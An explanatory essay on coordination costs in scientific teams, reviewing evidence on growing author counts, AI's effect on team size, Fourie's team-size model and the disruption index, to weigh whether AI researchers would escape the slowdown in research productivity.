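# Team Size and Coordination Costs in Research, and Whether AI Researchers Would Avoid Them

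## Research teams, coordination and the argument about AI

Most scientific papers today have several authors, and the average number has risen for decades across fields. The main reason to have a team is that it can bring together people who know different things. But somebody has to divide the work, pass information around, and check and combine the results, all of which takes time. The time and quality that a team loses in these ways is its *coordination cost*, which arises even when everyone wants the same thing. Would AI researchers avoid this cost? They could be copies of one trained model, or parts of a single system with one plan, and some writers on AI have argued that such researchers would work together far better than people do.

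Whether AI researchers would avoid coordination costs affects how much automated research would speed up progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI able to stand in for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, to delay the large gains. Any such forecast needs an assumption about how output grows with the number of researchers. The case for very fast progress is stronger if a thousand AI researchers lose almost nothing to coordination than if they lose as much as a thousand people do.

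### The fall in research productivity

Interest in the question also comes from a puzzle about human research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and traced both through various industries, products and firms. They found that research effort had risen substantially while productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

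Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay on the dispute that followed, explains the calculation. Chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year. If the number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 and the growth rate did not change, output per researcher must have fallen by the same factor, or about 7% a year. The researcher numbers are estimates based on the R&D spending of dozens of semiconductor firms, not headcounts. They contain no information about how the researchers worked together, so the calculation shows a fall in output per researcher without identifying its cause.

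People disagree about the cause of the slowdown. Some think ideas are getting harder to find because earlier researchers answered the easy questions. Others think research is badly organized, and that the same effort would achieve more under better arrangements. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards the second view in *Could AI slow science?*. They point out that better tools and whole new fields, such as genetics and computer science, keep opening up easy questions, and they conclude that a shortage of easy questions can at best partly explain slowdowns within a field. Even that is a significant concession, because it could apply to the slowdown in chip density.

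The bad organization they describe also concerns a field's attention and incentives more than the size of its teams. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when publications flood a field, readers concentrate on work that is already famous and are less likely to notice an unfamiliar idea. Universities reward paper counts, which pushes researchers towards safe projects. A field of only solo authors could suffer from both problems. AI would not obviously solve either, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to make things worse by speeding up the production of papers.

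The two views also overlap. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists, among the barriers to progress, the growing amount a researcher has to learn before contributing anything, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Researchers can cope by specializing and working with other specialists. If this is why teams have grown, their coordination costs are real but follow from the difficulty of the problems, and smaller teams would not remove the cause. AI might still avoid these costs, because a single model can have the training of many specialists and might therefore need fewer colleagues.

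Some economists doubt that research productivity has fallen. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patenting of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of R&D had risen on average. But for the same growth in patents, firms grew less than before. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study tested whether patents had become more trivial by counting only breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977. Asterisk attributes the slower growth to markets in which more innovative firms no longer win customers from less innovative ones.

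If that is right, company laboratories have much less of a shortfall for coordination to explain. But I would not treat patents as a reliable count of ideas, because firms can also become more willing to patent the ideas they have.

 The objection also has less force for chips, where density is a property of the product itself, whoever wins the market.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave an early version of the whole argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that "human science scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists" and that an extra decade did more for a field than extra people. He thought the most plausible explanations lay in human bureaucracy and process, and that a single AI spreading onto more hardware would not necessarily share the problem.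 He also said that the sociology of science was not his field, and he offered no data on teams. Later research on team size allows a more definite version:

1. Research teams have grown.
2. Larger teams do less disruptive work than smaller ones, or produce less per person.
3. Coordination costs cause much of that shortfall.
4. Copied or unified AI researchers would not bear those costs.

The conclusion is that automated research would escape part of the slowdown.

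Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. In this literature, work counts as disruptive when later papers cite it without citing the earlier works it built on. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the usual score penalizes large teams for their longer reference lists, and that large teams are more disruptive under a better measure. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied the same month that the new measure is the faulty one.

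The evidence for lower output per person does not depend on that dispute. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) covers about 1.5 million publications responding to societal crises. Their impact rose roughly with the logarithm of team size, so going from 5 authors to 10 would add about as much as going from 50 to 100. Larger teams had more impact in total, but each additional author added less, and how quickly the gains shrank varied by crisis.

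If large teams do fall short, coordination need not be the reason. Large teams may take on different problems, and their members may want different things, such as credit, careers or less effort. Losses from these differing aims are *incentive costs*, and better communication would not remove them. *Synergy, not size* (2025) fits a model in which a team's benefits and organizational costs grow with its size at separate rates, which vary by discipline. In physics, history and sociology, among others, the fitted rates imply a best team size, but where costs grow too fast relative to benefits, the model has no such optimum. The cost in this model is a fitted parameter that could reflect anything that worsens as teams grow, so the fit gives the third premise only weak support.

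Yudkowsky himself offered two readings of the evidence under which the fourth premise would matter little. Problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields add scientists, or discoveries may have to come one after another, so that extra people have little to do until somebody finishes the current step. He noted that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests that the company expected its best returns from discoveries that depended on earlier ones. On either reading, human scientists already work together about as well as the problems allow, and AIs expanding onto new hardware would not scale much better. Yudkowsky thought these readings overrated human institutions, but he gave no measurement to support that judgement.

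Doubts about the premises compound. For example, if large teams accounted for half of the slowdown, coordination costs accounted for half of that, and AI researchers avoided half of those costs, automation would recover an eighth of the slowdown. The second premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a difference between large and small teams at one time does not show that growing teams caused a decline over time.

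Even if the argument fails, AI could speed up research by adding researchers. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky draws a similar lesson about human innovation, recommending a focus on population over trying to recapture a "golden age" culture. On that view, the number of researchers matters most, and an AI workforce that coordinates no better than people would still be valuable.

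### Authors and citations

Studies of team size nearly always count the authors on a paper or the inventors on a patent. Author counts are easy to collect for millions of papers, but they can overstate or understate a team's size.

Author counts miss people because authorship has conditions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets out four in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*: an author must contribute substantially to the work, help to write or critically review the text, approve the final version, and accept accountability for it. Contributors who meet fewer than four should be listed in the acknowledgements instead. In *Women are credited less in science than men*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) matched university payroll records for 9,778 research teams to the teams' articles and patents. Of the 128,859 people employed, only about 17% appeared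 as an author or inventor in the period studied. The share was 46% for faculty and 9% for research staff. A "team" here means everyone on a lead researcher's grants, which is broader than the group behind any one paper, so these figures overstate the undercount per paper.

Author counts also include people who did little. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* pooled ten surveys, in which 20% of health researchers reported that their departments automatically put senior members on every submitted article. An earlier review by the same researchers found that more than a quarter of respondents considered at least one co-author on their paper honorary, and that this share rose to more than half when respondents applied the ICMJE criteria.

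Padding of this kind matters to the second premise because it lowers output per author even if everyone works as well as before. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) suggests padding as one cause of a decline in output per author, but this assumes that better tools have cancelled out the rising costs of collaboration. Without that assumption, coordination costs could explain the same decline, and author counts alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

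AI will make author counts even harder to interpret. The ICMJE tells authors not to list AI tools as co-authors, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the work. Under that rule, a paper by one scientist who directed a hundred AI systems would be counted as having a team size of one.

The quality of research is harder to measure than the size of the team, so most studies use citations. The number of citations a paper receives gives a rough idea of how much notice other researchers took of it. Studies can also check whether later papers cite it together with the earlier works it references, which gives some idea of whether it replaced those works or added to them. Both methods depend on citation habits, and Huang and Xie found that larger teams tend to cite more references.

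### Agents and copies

An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. A research agent might search the literature, write code, run an experiment and read the results before choosing its next step. The trained model is a set of files, so a company can run many copies of it. The copies start with the same skills, but each has its own task and information, and it can use another copy's findings only after getting them through a message or a shared record. *Copied AI researchers* are many agents run in this way. A *unified AI researcher* is a single AI system that directs all the work, with one plan and one shared memory.

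Yudkowsky discusses a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a World Team over the internet, with about five thousand people voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest regular members could have alone, but it could not pass its best player's skill to everyone else, a problem copied AI researchers would not have. The team also had no way for one member to analyse a position and then pass the resulting state of mind to a hundred others, who would each explore a variation and pool their findings. Copying a model does not by itself provide this second ability, which is closer to what a unified system would have. The match is weak evidence about how well human teams scale, since Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions.

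Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* combines the two arrangements. In it, copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, while a central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialized copies and absorbs what they learn. The copies exchange internal representations instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel gives this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also expects the AI workers to pursue the company's interests and have none of their own, which would remove incentive costs. That would not by itself remove coordination costs, because two copies with the same goal can still run the same experiment if neither knows what the other is doing.

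## How research teams have grown, and what AI is doing to their size

Research teams have grown in almost every field studied. The standard figures, published in 2007, come from 19.9 million articles in the Web of Science, a citation database, and 2.1 million US patents. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even mathematicians, who need little equipment and have a reputation for working alone, increased their share of co-written papers from 19% to 57%. Patents had 1.7 inventors on average in 1975 and 2.3 in 2000. The arts and humanities were the only area where single authors still wrote over 90% of papers.

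Team papers were also cited more often. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Teams have more members who can cite their own work, but removing self-citations typically cut the advantage by only 5 to 10%. The change was greatest among the most-cited papers in science. In the 1950s, a solo author was more likely than a team to write one, but by the late 1990s a team paper was about six times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

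This advantage is per paper. Team papers in 2000 received 2.1 times as many citations as solo papers, but they had more than 3.5 authors on average, since the overall average of 3.5 includes solo papers. They therefore received at most about 60% as many citations per author. But a scientist in a team usually spends less time on each paper than a solo author does, so citations per author on a paper are a poor measure of what a scientist achieves in a year.

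*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* found that the average number of authors per paper kept rising between 2000 and 2024 in all 23 of its fields. In computer science it went from 2.6 to 4.6. Medical papers now average more than six authors, while mathematics papers still average fewer than three.

Particle physics has the longest author lists. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations, which run two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. According to the Web of Science Group (2020), the paper had 5,153 authors at more than 500 institutional addresses. A few very long lists can pull up an average, as they do in multidisciplinary journals, where *Appendix B. Hyperauthorship data for ASJC categories in 2024* gives a mean of 7.5 authors but a median of 5. In food science the mean is 6.3 and the median 6, which suggests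 that a typical team there has about six people.

### Why teams grew

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones mentioned earlier) set out one explanation in 2009. In his account, the burden of knowledge leads researchers to specialize, so they need larger teams. Differences between fields fit this account. In 2020 the average article in one cancer immunotherapy journal had 9.6 authors, while 93% of the articles in a classics journal had only one. Immunologists need several complementary laboratory methods for a single result, and few people are expert in all of them.

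Work that combines disciplines needs more authors, but it cannot account for the whole trend. *Shifting norms* compared five journals in computing and engineering. The three that attract multidisciplinary work, such as *AI in Medicine*, had longer author lists. But the lists had grown since 1990 in all five, including *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, which publishes within a single discipline. Specialization inside that discipline could still explain the journal's growth in authors.

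Costly equipment explains the size of teams well for the Higgs paper and much of laboratory science. Even if an AI had the training of many specialists, people would still have to build and run a particle detector. But equipment doesn't explain well why teams grew nearly as quickly in economics, sociology and mathematics. Growth in the number of researchers, which might lead a field to divide its work more finely, seems to have had only a small effect. In science and engineering, a field that doubled in size gained only about 2% in average team size, which would account for about 9% of the growth in team size.

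Cheaper communication could have affected every field at once. If it was the main cause, teams grew partly because coordination had become easier, so larger teams are not evidence that researchers are losing more of their time to it. A scientist with six collaborators on email may spend more hours coordinating than one with two collaborators on paper mail, but less time per collaborator.

Of these causes, only looser authorship rules would make the first premise false, because they lengthen author lists without adding anyone to the work. *Shifting norms* looked for such padding by dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors and adding up each author's shares over a year. Output measured this way fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020, which either padding or coordination costs could explain. Padding probably exaggerates the growth of teams, by an amount that cannot be determined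 from these data, but it is unlikely to explain all of the growth in author counts, because it would have to be common in many fields with different customs.

### The return of solo papers

The share of papers with a single author has started to rise after falling for decades. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, counted how many authors each submission had on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Solo papers fell from 20.6% of submissions in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024. They rose to 11.2% in 2025 and to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.1% in the same quarter of 2025.

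The share of single-author papers rose within all eight of arXiv's subject categories, so a change in the mix of fields did not cause the rise. Delays in adding co-authors did not cause it either, since 99.88% of the papers that had one author in April 2022 still had one four years later. Alsudais found a similar rise in OpenAlex, a much broader database of publications, although its most recent records are less reliable.

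But teams have not necessarily shrunk. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 44% more solo papers than a year before, and 17% more papers with several authors. Researchers may be keeping their teams and writing extra papers alone. Alsudais did not test whether AI was responsible. Later figures will be harder to interpret, because on 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. This restricts prolific solo authors more than teams, whose members can take turns submitting.

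*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) makes a stronger case that AI is involved. Matsui compared authorship trends in OpenAlex before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 23 of 26 fields, the decline in solo authorship slowed or reversed. The change was large in mathematics, psychology and computer science, and close to zero in chemistry and physics, where co-authors often work at a bench or an instrument. The average number of authors also began to grow more slowly or to fall in most fields, though less consistently.

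The shift was at least as strong among researchers who had rarely or never published alone. Researchers who wrote solo papers stayed near the subjects of their earlier joint work and covered a narrower range than researchers who kept writing with others. Solo papers in general also moved towards computational topics. One would expect all of this if AI had taken over the coding and analysis that co-authors used to do.

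The timing fits less well. The solo share on arXiv fell another 1.1 percentage points in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, and it also fell that year in the OpenAlex articles Alsudais checked. The effect may have come late, since papers take time to write and the tools of 2023 could do much less of a co-author's job than those of 2026. But Matsui chose the 2022 date as a convention, and a slower decline after it is weak evidence about any particular tool. The rebound was also largest among preprints, which anyone can produce easily with AI, and Matsui did not measure the quality of the new solo papers.

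AI may have taken over the language help that some co-authors provided. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, studied 109,393 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*. When the first author worked in a country where most people are not native English speakers, the average team shrank from 6.54 authors in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025. When the first author worked in an English-speaking country, the average stayed at 6.61. The share of papers in the first group with a co-author in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8% in 2019 to 12.2% in 2025.

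A co-author who mainly polished the English would be among the easiest for AI to replace, but the study covers only one journal and has no information on who used AI. Political tension between China and Western countries has also reduced collaboration, although the decline appeared in Europe, Africa and Latin America as well as in Asia.

In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated AI use in 144,930 papers by scoring how much of the wording AI appeared to have changed. Papers with higher scores tended to have smaller teams, though the evidence was weaker for the *Nature* family of journals. They excluded solo papers, so the return of the solo author cannot explain the result. The score can also pick up professional editing or the habits of authors who write in a second language, and it does not detect AI used for anything other than writing.

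### Larger projects and shorter author lists

A study of grant applications found the opposite. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined proposals to a large international funding agency, including those it rejected. Projects that used AI had larger teams, covered a broader set of tasks and devoted more of their resources to people. Their later scientific results improved modestly, and most of the improvement came from the best-performing projects. The researchers interpret this as AI reorganizing how scientists work, with any gains in efficiency still to come.

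In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to search 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 for those that used AI. They identified 310,957, less than 1% of the total. These papers had 1.33 fewer authors on average than papers that did not use AI, a difference of 19%. Most of the difference was in junior researchers, meaning those who had not yet led a project. Teams without AI had an average of 2.89 junior researchers, and teams with AI had 1.99. The number of established researchers differed less, averaging 4.01 without AI and 3.58 with it.

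Both findings can be true, because a proposal lists the people on a whole project, while a paper lists those behind one result. If a laboratory hires five more people and divides its work into twice as many papers, its team has grown, but each author list may be shorter. Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. This is consistent with the explanation, but they did not test it.

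Neither study isolates the effect of AI. Analysing an existing dataset takes fewer people than growing cells, whatever software they use, and AI papers cluster in data-rich areas, so their teams may be smaller for that reason. An ambitious project may also add AI because it is already large. Most of the papers Hao and colleagues studied used older AI methods, such as image classifiers and statistical pattern-finding, which can replace some analysis but cannot draft a paper or plan an experiment. The study also left out mathematics and computer science, where current AI might be expected to replace co-authors first.

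### A model in which teams grow and then shrink

Johan Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, has a model in which AI makes teams larger at first and smaller later. In Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, a laboratory has one leader, who supplies judgement: choosing what to study and evaluating the results. The rest of the work is execution, such as running experiments, writing code and working out proofs. The laboratory's output is

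C^(1−β) × X^β

where C is the leader's judgement, X is the total amount of execution, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Since β is below 1 and there is only one leader, doubling the execution less than doubles the output.

Some share φ of the execution tasks will always need a person. AI gradually takes over the others, and *s* is the share of all tasks that it does at a given time. An AI does a task for a fraction *r* of what a team member costs, so the cost of a unit of execution is proportional to 1 − (1 − *r*)*s* and falls as *s* rises. As the cost falls, the laboratory adds execution until one more unit would cost more than it is worth. With β at 0.6, each 1% fall in cost raises the amount of execution by about 2.5%.

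Members do whatever AI does not, so their number is proportional to X × (1 − s). As AI improves, X rises and 1 − s falls. The following figures come from Fourie's formulas with β = 0.6, r = 0.1 and no tasks that need a person. Execution and the number of members both start at 1.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Amount of execution | Number of members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
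| 75% | 17 | 4.2 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

At first the laboratory expands so much that it needs more people, even though each unit of work needs fewer. Near full automation, further expansion cannot make up for how little human work each unit needs, and the team shrinks until the leader works alone with the machines. Fourie proves that team size can rise and then fall at most once. If it does, it peaks when the share of tasks done by AI reaches (β − r) / (β(1 − r)), or about 93% in this example.

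With the same values, team size never peaks in a field where people remain necessary for more than 7.4% of tasks. The laboratory's expansion always creates more human work than AI removes, so team size keeps rising towards a limit. On these numbers, AI would not shrink teams in most laboratory sciences.

The expansion in Fourie's model is hard to believe. At the peak, just below 93%, one leader oversees almost ninety times as much execution as before. This is possible because the leader's attention is the only organizational limit in the model and an extra member costs only a wage. Members never have to brief one another or reconcile conflicting results. Including this work would make the growth phase smaller. The model also predicts that teams will eventually shrink, even though it doesn't assume that AI systems coordinate better than people, so a fall in team size would not be evidence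 for the fourth premise.

### The null result and the forecast

To test the model, Fourie estimated how much of each field's work requires people by scoring 120 abstracts from each of 30 fields, from 0 for theory, computation or existing data to 1 for laboratory, clinical or field work. Algebra and theoretical computer science averaged zero, and organic chemistry averaged above 0.9. The model predicts that during the growth phase, author lists will lengthen faster in fields with less physical work.

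Fourie then followed 2,279 principal investigators, the researchers who lead laboratories or projects, through 36,186 preprints up to December 2025. He compared investigators whose earlier work was more physical with others in the same field whose work was less physical. As AI improved, the difference in how quickly their author lists grew was slightly opposite to the predicted direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero (an estimate of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.26). The number of papers per investigator did not respond either. A provisional extension to June 2026 did not change the main result.

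Fourie's explanation is that too few researchers had adopted capable AI. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, 20% regularly used coding agents, and the surge in use had begun only in late December 2025. The explanation is reasonable, but the data still don't support the model, since the same result would appear if AI had no effect on team size. The model also fits poorly with Matsui's finding that growth in average author counts slowed after 2022 in most fields, including some where Fourie would expect teams to be growing fastest.

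The forecast depends on a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the length at which AI succeeds half the time. Fourie assumes that AI can do half of all codifiable research tasks once this length matches that of the median research task, which he puts at between 2 and 24 hours. On his assumptions, AI can do about 91% of them once the length is roughly ten times that of the median task. This share is his median estimate of the threshold for a peak.

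If METR's trend continues, the size of a team whose tasks AI could all eventually do would peak in early 2027, with a 90% interval from mid-2026 to early 2028. If researchers need six months to two years to adopt the tools and publish the results, the central estimate moves to mid-2028. These dates also assume that everyone eventually adopts AI for everything it can do. When Fourie instead let adoption level off somewhere between 80% and 100%, team size peaked in only half of his simulations.

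The model also keeps prices fixed, and its forecast is sensitive to them. In the model, cheaper AI makes teams shrink later because it encourages the laboratory to expand even more. If an AI did a task for 1% of a member's cost instead of 10%, the threshold in the example would rise from 93% to 99%. Team size would then never peak in a field that needed people for just 1% of its tasks.

The abstract scores are another weak point because they measure physical work, and research may also need people to check whether a proof is sound or a result is interesting. If somebody other than the leader had to do even a tenth of the work in algebra, the model with its original prices would predict no peak there.

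Fourie says what would count against the forecast. Once capability tests and adoption surveys show that AI is doing more than the threshold share of tasks in practice, author counts should peak in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science. He plans to check this in the first half of 2030, using records up to the end of 2029. If neither field has peaked, at least one part of the forecast is wrong: the model, the link from software tasks to research, the near-zero share of human tasks, or the use of author counts to measure employment. If author counts still track employment, a second turning point would contradict the claim that team size changes direction at most once.

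The first condition makes the forecast hard to refute, since slow adoption could explain a missing peak. The order in which fields peak is easier to check, because the most codifiable fields should peak first. If heavily physical fields peaked before them, that would count against the model, at least in combination with Fourie's scores. So far the arXiv figures show no clear order. In early 2026 the share of solo papers was above its 2025 average by 2.0 percentage points in computer science, 1.9 in physics and 1.6 in mathematics. This is a rough comparison, because solo papers can increase without laboratories changing size, and arXiv's physics category combines theorists with large experimental collaborations.

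## The finding that small teams produce more disruptive work

The growth of teams matters to the argument mainly if larger teams do a different kind of work from smaller ones. The best-known evidence that they do is a 2019 paper in *Nature*, which reported that papers, patents and software from larger teams tend to be less disruptive. The finding is about the kind of work teams do, not their output per person, and it rests on a score called the *disruption index*, or D.

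### The disruption index

D compares how later papers cite a work with how they cite the earlier works it built on. To calculate it for a given paper, take every later paper that cites either that paper or at least one of its references, and count three groups:

- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
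- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The score is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose 8 later papers cite the paper but none of its references, 2 cite both, and 10 cite only the references. Then D is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2 + 10), or 0.30. D is 1 if every later paper in the count cites the work without its references, and −1 if every one cites both. A positive score suggests that the work has replaced its predecessors, because most later papers that cite it don't cite them. Work with a negative score is *developmental*. Most later papers that cite it also cite its predecessors, so it seems to have added to them.

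N_R changes the size of the score but not its sign. In the example, if 990 papers instead of 10 cited only the references, D would be 0.006. Most real papers have a large N_R because they cite works much better known than themselves. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, examined 22 million articles with at least ten citations. The median article's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the article. Across a broader set of 42 million articles, the median D was about −0.0001, and only 38% of articles had a positive score.

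A paper's most-cited reference typically receives about 40% of the citations to all its references. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that D mainly measures whether a paper displaces that one reference. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a D of 0.96, and its most-cited reference is a rival model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey that turned out to be wrong. A 1999 Human Genome Project paper with a similarly high citation count has a D of −0.017. But a high score does not always mean the earlier work was mistaken. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers scores 0.71, and its most-cited reference is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness paper, whose theorems are still valid.

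The index was originally a measure for patents. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, scored an invention by giving each later patent a 1 if it cited only the invention, −1 if it cited both the invention and its predecessors, and 0 if it cited only the predecessors. D is the average of these scores. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, scored 1.00. A Monsanto patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's own weedkiller scored −0.85, and all 150 later patents that cited it also cited at least one of its predecessors.

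Scores can change as citations accumulate. PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, scored 0.16 five years after its patent and 0.37 by 2010. A study's *citation window* is the number of years after publication during which it counts citations.

Work with a low D can still be important. Funk and Owen-Smith note that technologies that improve on their predecessors account for most of the economic and social returns from technological progress. Lin and colleagues found that 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers (21%) had a negative D, and that Nobel papers were three to six times as common among strongly developmental papers as in the literature generally. The steady increase in chip density, the best-known case of falling research productivity, also looks more like development than disruption. If large teams are good at development, their low D scores do little to explain why that kind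 of progress now takes more researchers.

### Results for papers, patents and software

Wu, Wang and Evans reported the 2019 result in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, calculated D for those they could, and ranked them by it. The table shows how far the average rank fell between teams of one and teams of fifty.

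| Type of work | Number collected | Number with a D score | Fall in average rank, 1 to 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 42 million | 24.2 million | 70 percentiles |
| Patents | 5 million | 2.5 million | 30 percentiles |
| Software projects | 16 million | 26,900 | 50 percentiles |

The average fell with each additional member in all three datasets. The software result rests on far fewer projects than the headline total, since only about one in 600 had a score. Programmers do not write reference lists, so Wu and colleagues counted project A as citing project B when a core member of A copied B's code while working on A. Of the scored projects, 69% had a D of exactly 1, which leaves little variation for team size to explain.

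The range from one to fifty members also makes the change sound more typical than it is, because 98% of papers have ten authors or fewer. But the difference is large even between one and ten authors. Solo papers were about six times as likely as ten-author papers to be among the most disruptive 5% of all papers (8.6% compared with 1.4%).

Citations showed the opposite pattern. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, and teams of ten were 50% more likely to do so. The gap in D between small and large teams was widest among highly cited papers, where small teams' papers were the most disruptive and large teams' papers were the most developmental. So the result does not come from solo papers whose scores depend on only a few citations.

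Percentiles can make small differences in D look large, because most scores are close to zero. In the same data, review articles had an average D of −0.0009, which is at the 46th percentile. The research papers those reviews cited had an average D of 0.0008, which is at the 77th percentile. A difference of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to 1, therefore covers 31 percentiles.

In an earlier preprint version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) estimated that D falls by 0.00027 with each additional author. On that estimate, a difference of about six authors corresponds to a difference in D as large as the gap between original research and reviews. The effect is tiny on the full scale of D, but not negligible compared with the differences between ordinary papers.

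To check whether D tracks what scientists mean by disruption, Wu and colleagues asked 20 scientists to name disruptive and developmental papers in their fields. The 104 papers named as disruptive had an average D of 0.21, in the top 2%, while the 86 named as developmental averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. The agreement is encouraging, but the panel was small. The researchers had also shown each scientist one example of each kind, and these examples matched the index.

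#### Exceptions

The decline in D with team size appeared in every period and in about 90% of disciplines. Wu and colleagues also examined 10,907 journals separately and found it in 86% of them. The only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. These fields publish much of their work at conferences, and the Web of Science data covered only journals, so missing papers may explain the exceptions. AI research is part of computer science, so the study provides little evidence about AI research teams.

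The patent result depends on whose citations are counted. Patent applicants cite earlier inventions, and the examiners who review their applications add more citations. Wu and colleagues used only the applicants' citations, arguing that examiners cite competing technologies instead of those the inventor built on. In the preprint, they compared the two sets of citations for 2009. D fell with team size when they used applicants' citations and rose when they used examiners'.

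This may be why Funk and Owen-Smith found a very small positive correlation, of 0.02, between D and the number of inventors in 2.9 million US patents. Their patents dated from 1977 to 2005, but the records distinguish the two kinds of citation only after 2001. There is a good case for preferring applicants' citations, but the patent result reverses depending on which citations are counted, so it supports a general rule about teams less strongly than the result for papers does.

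Growing teams are also unlikely to be the only reason science has become less disruptive by this measure. When Wu and colleagues plotted D against team size separately for each period, papers from earlier periods scored higher than later papers by teams of the same size. Another possible cause, raised in the preprint, is the growing stock of earlier papers that a new paper can build on or ignore.

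### Comparing authors with themselves

Large and small teams differ in many ways other than size. Surgeons rarely publish alone and mathematicians often do, so a simple comparison of team sizes partly compares surgery with mathematics. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, list thirteen checks on the original result for papers, including discipline, journal, year, topic and number of citations. D still fell as team size increased in all thirteen.

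Wu and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because small teams mostly wrote theory and large teams mostly ran experiments. They used figures as a rough sign of empirical work and divided 4,258 physics and related papers into those with figures and those without. D fell with team size in both groups. It also fell among review articles, so a different mix of reviews and original research can't have produced the result.

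Self-citation could also distort the comparison. Researchers who cite their own earlier paper may well cite its references again, which would lower its D, and large teams have more members to do this. Self-citations rose from 2.9% of citations for solo papers to about 30% for papers with fifty or more authors. D still declined with team size after self-citations were removed. The decline also held under three other definitions of the score, two of which ignored N_R. Anita Woolley, who studies teamwork at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine The Scientist that the work was "really carefully done".

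The most informative check compares papers by the same person. If large teams simply attract less disruptive scientists, a scientist's own papers should score about the same regardless of team size. In the published study, Wu and colleagues made this comparison across 96 million records, each linking one author to one paper, and D still fell as teams grew. The comparison relied on an algorithm to separate the papers of people with the same name. In a test against researchers with unique identifiers, the algorithm's precision was 78%, meaning that roughly a fifth of its matches were wrong.

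The preprint has a smaller but cleaner version of this comparison, and it is the only source for how much of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues took 88,863 researchers with Google Scholar profiles and calculated each researcher's average D at each team size. Each additional author was associated with a fall in D of 0.00027 across different researchers and 0.00018 within a single researcher's work. About a third of the effect therefore reflected differences between the people who work in large and small teams.

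They then added 100 variables describing each paper's topic, which a program had derived from titles and abstracts. Among papers by the same researcher, disruption now fell by 0.00017 with each additional author, 63% of the original figure.

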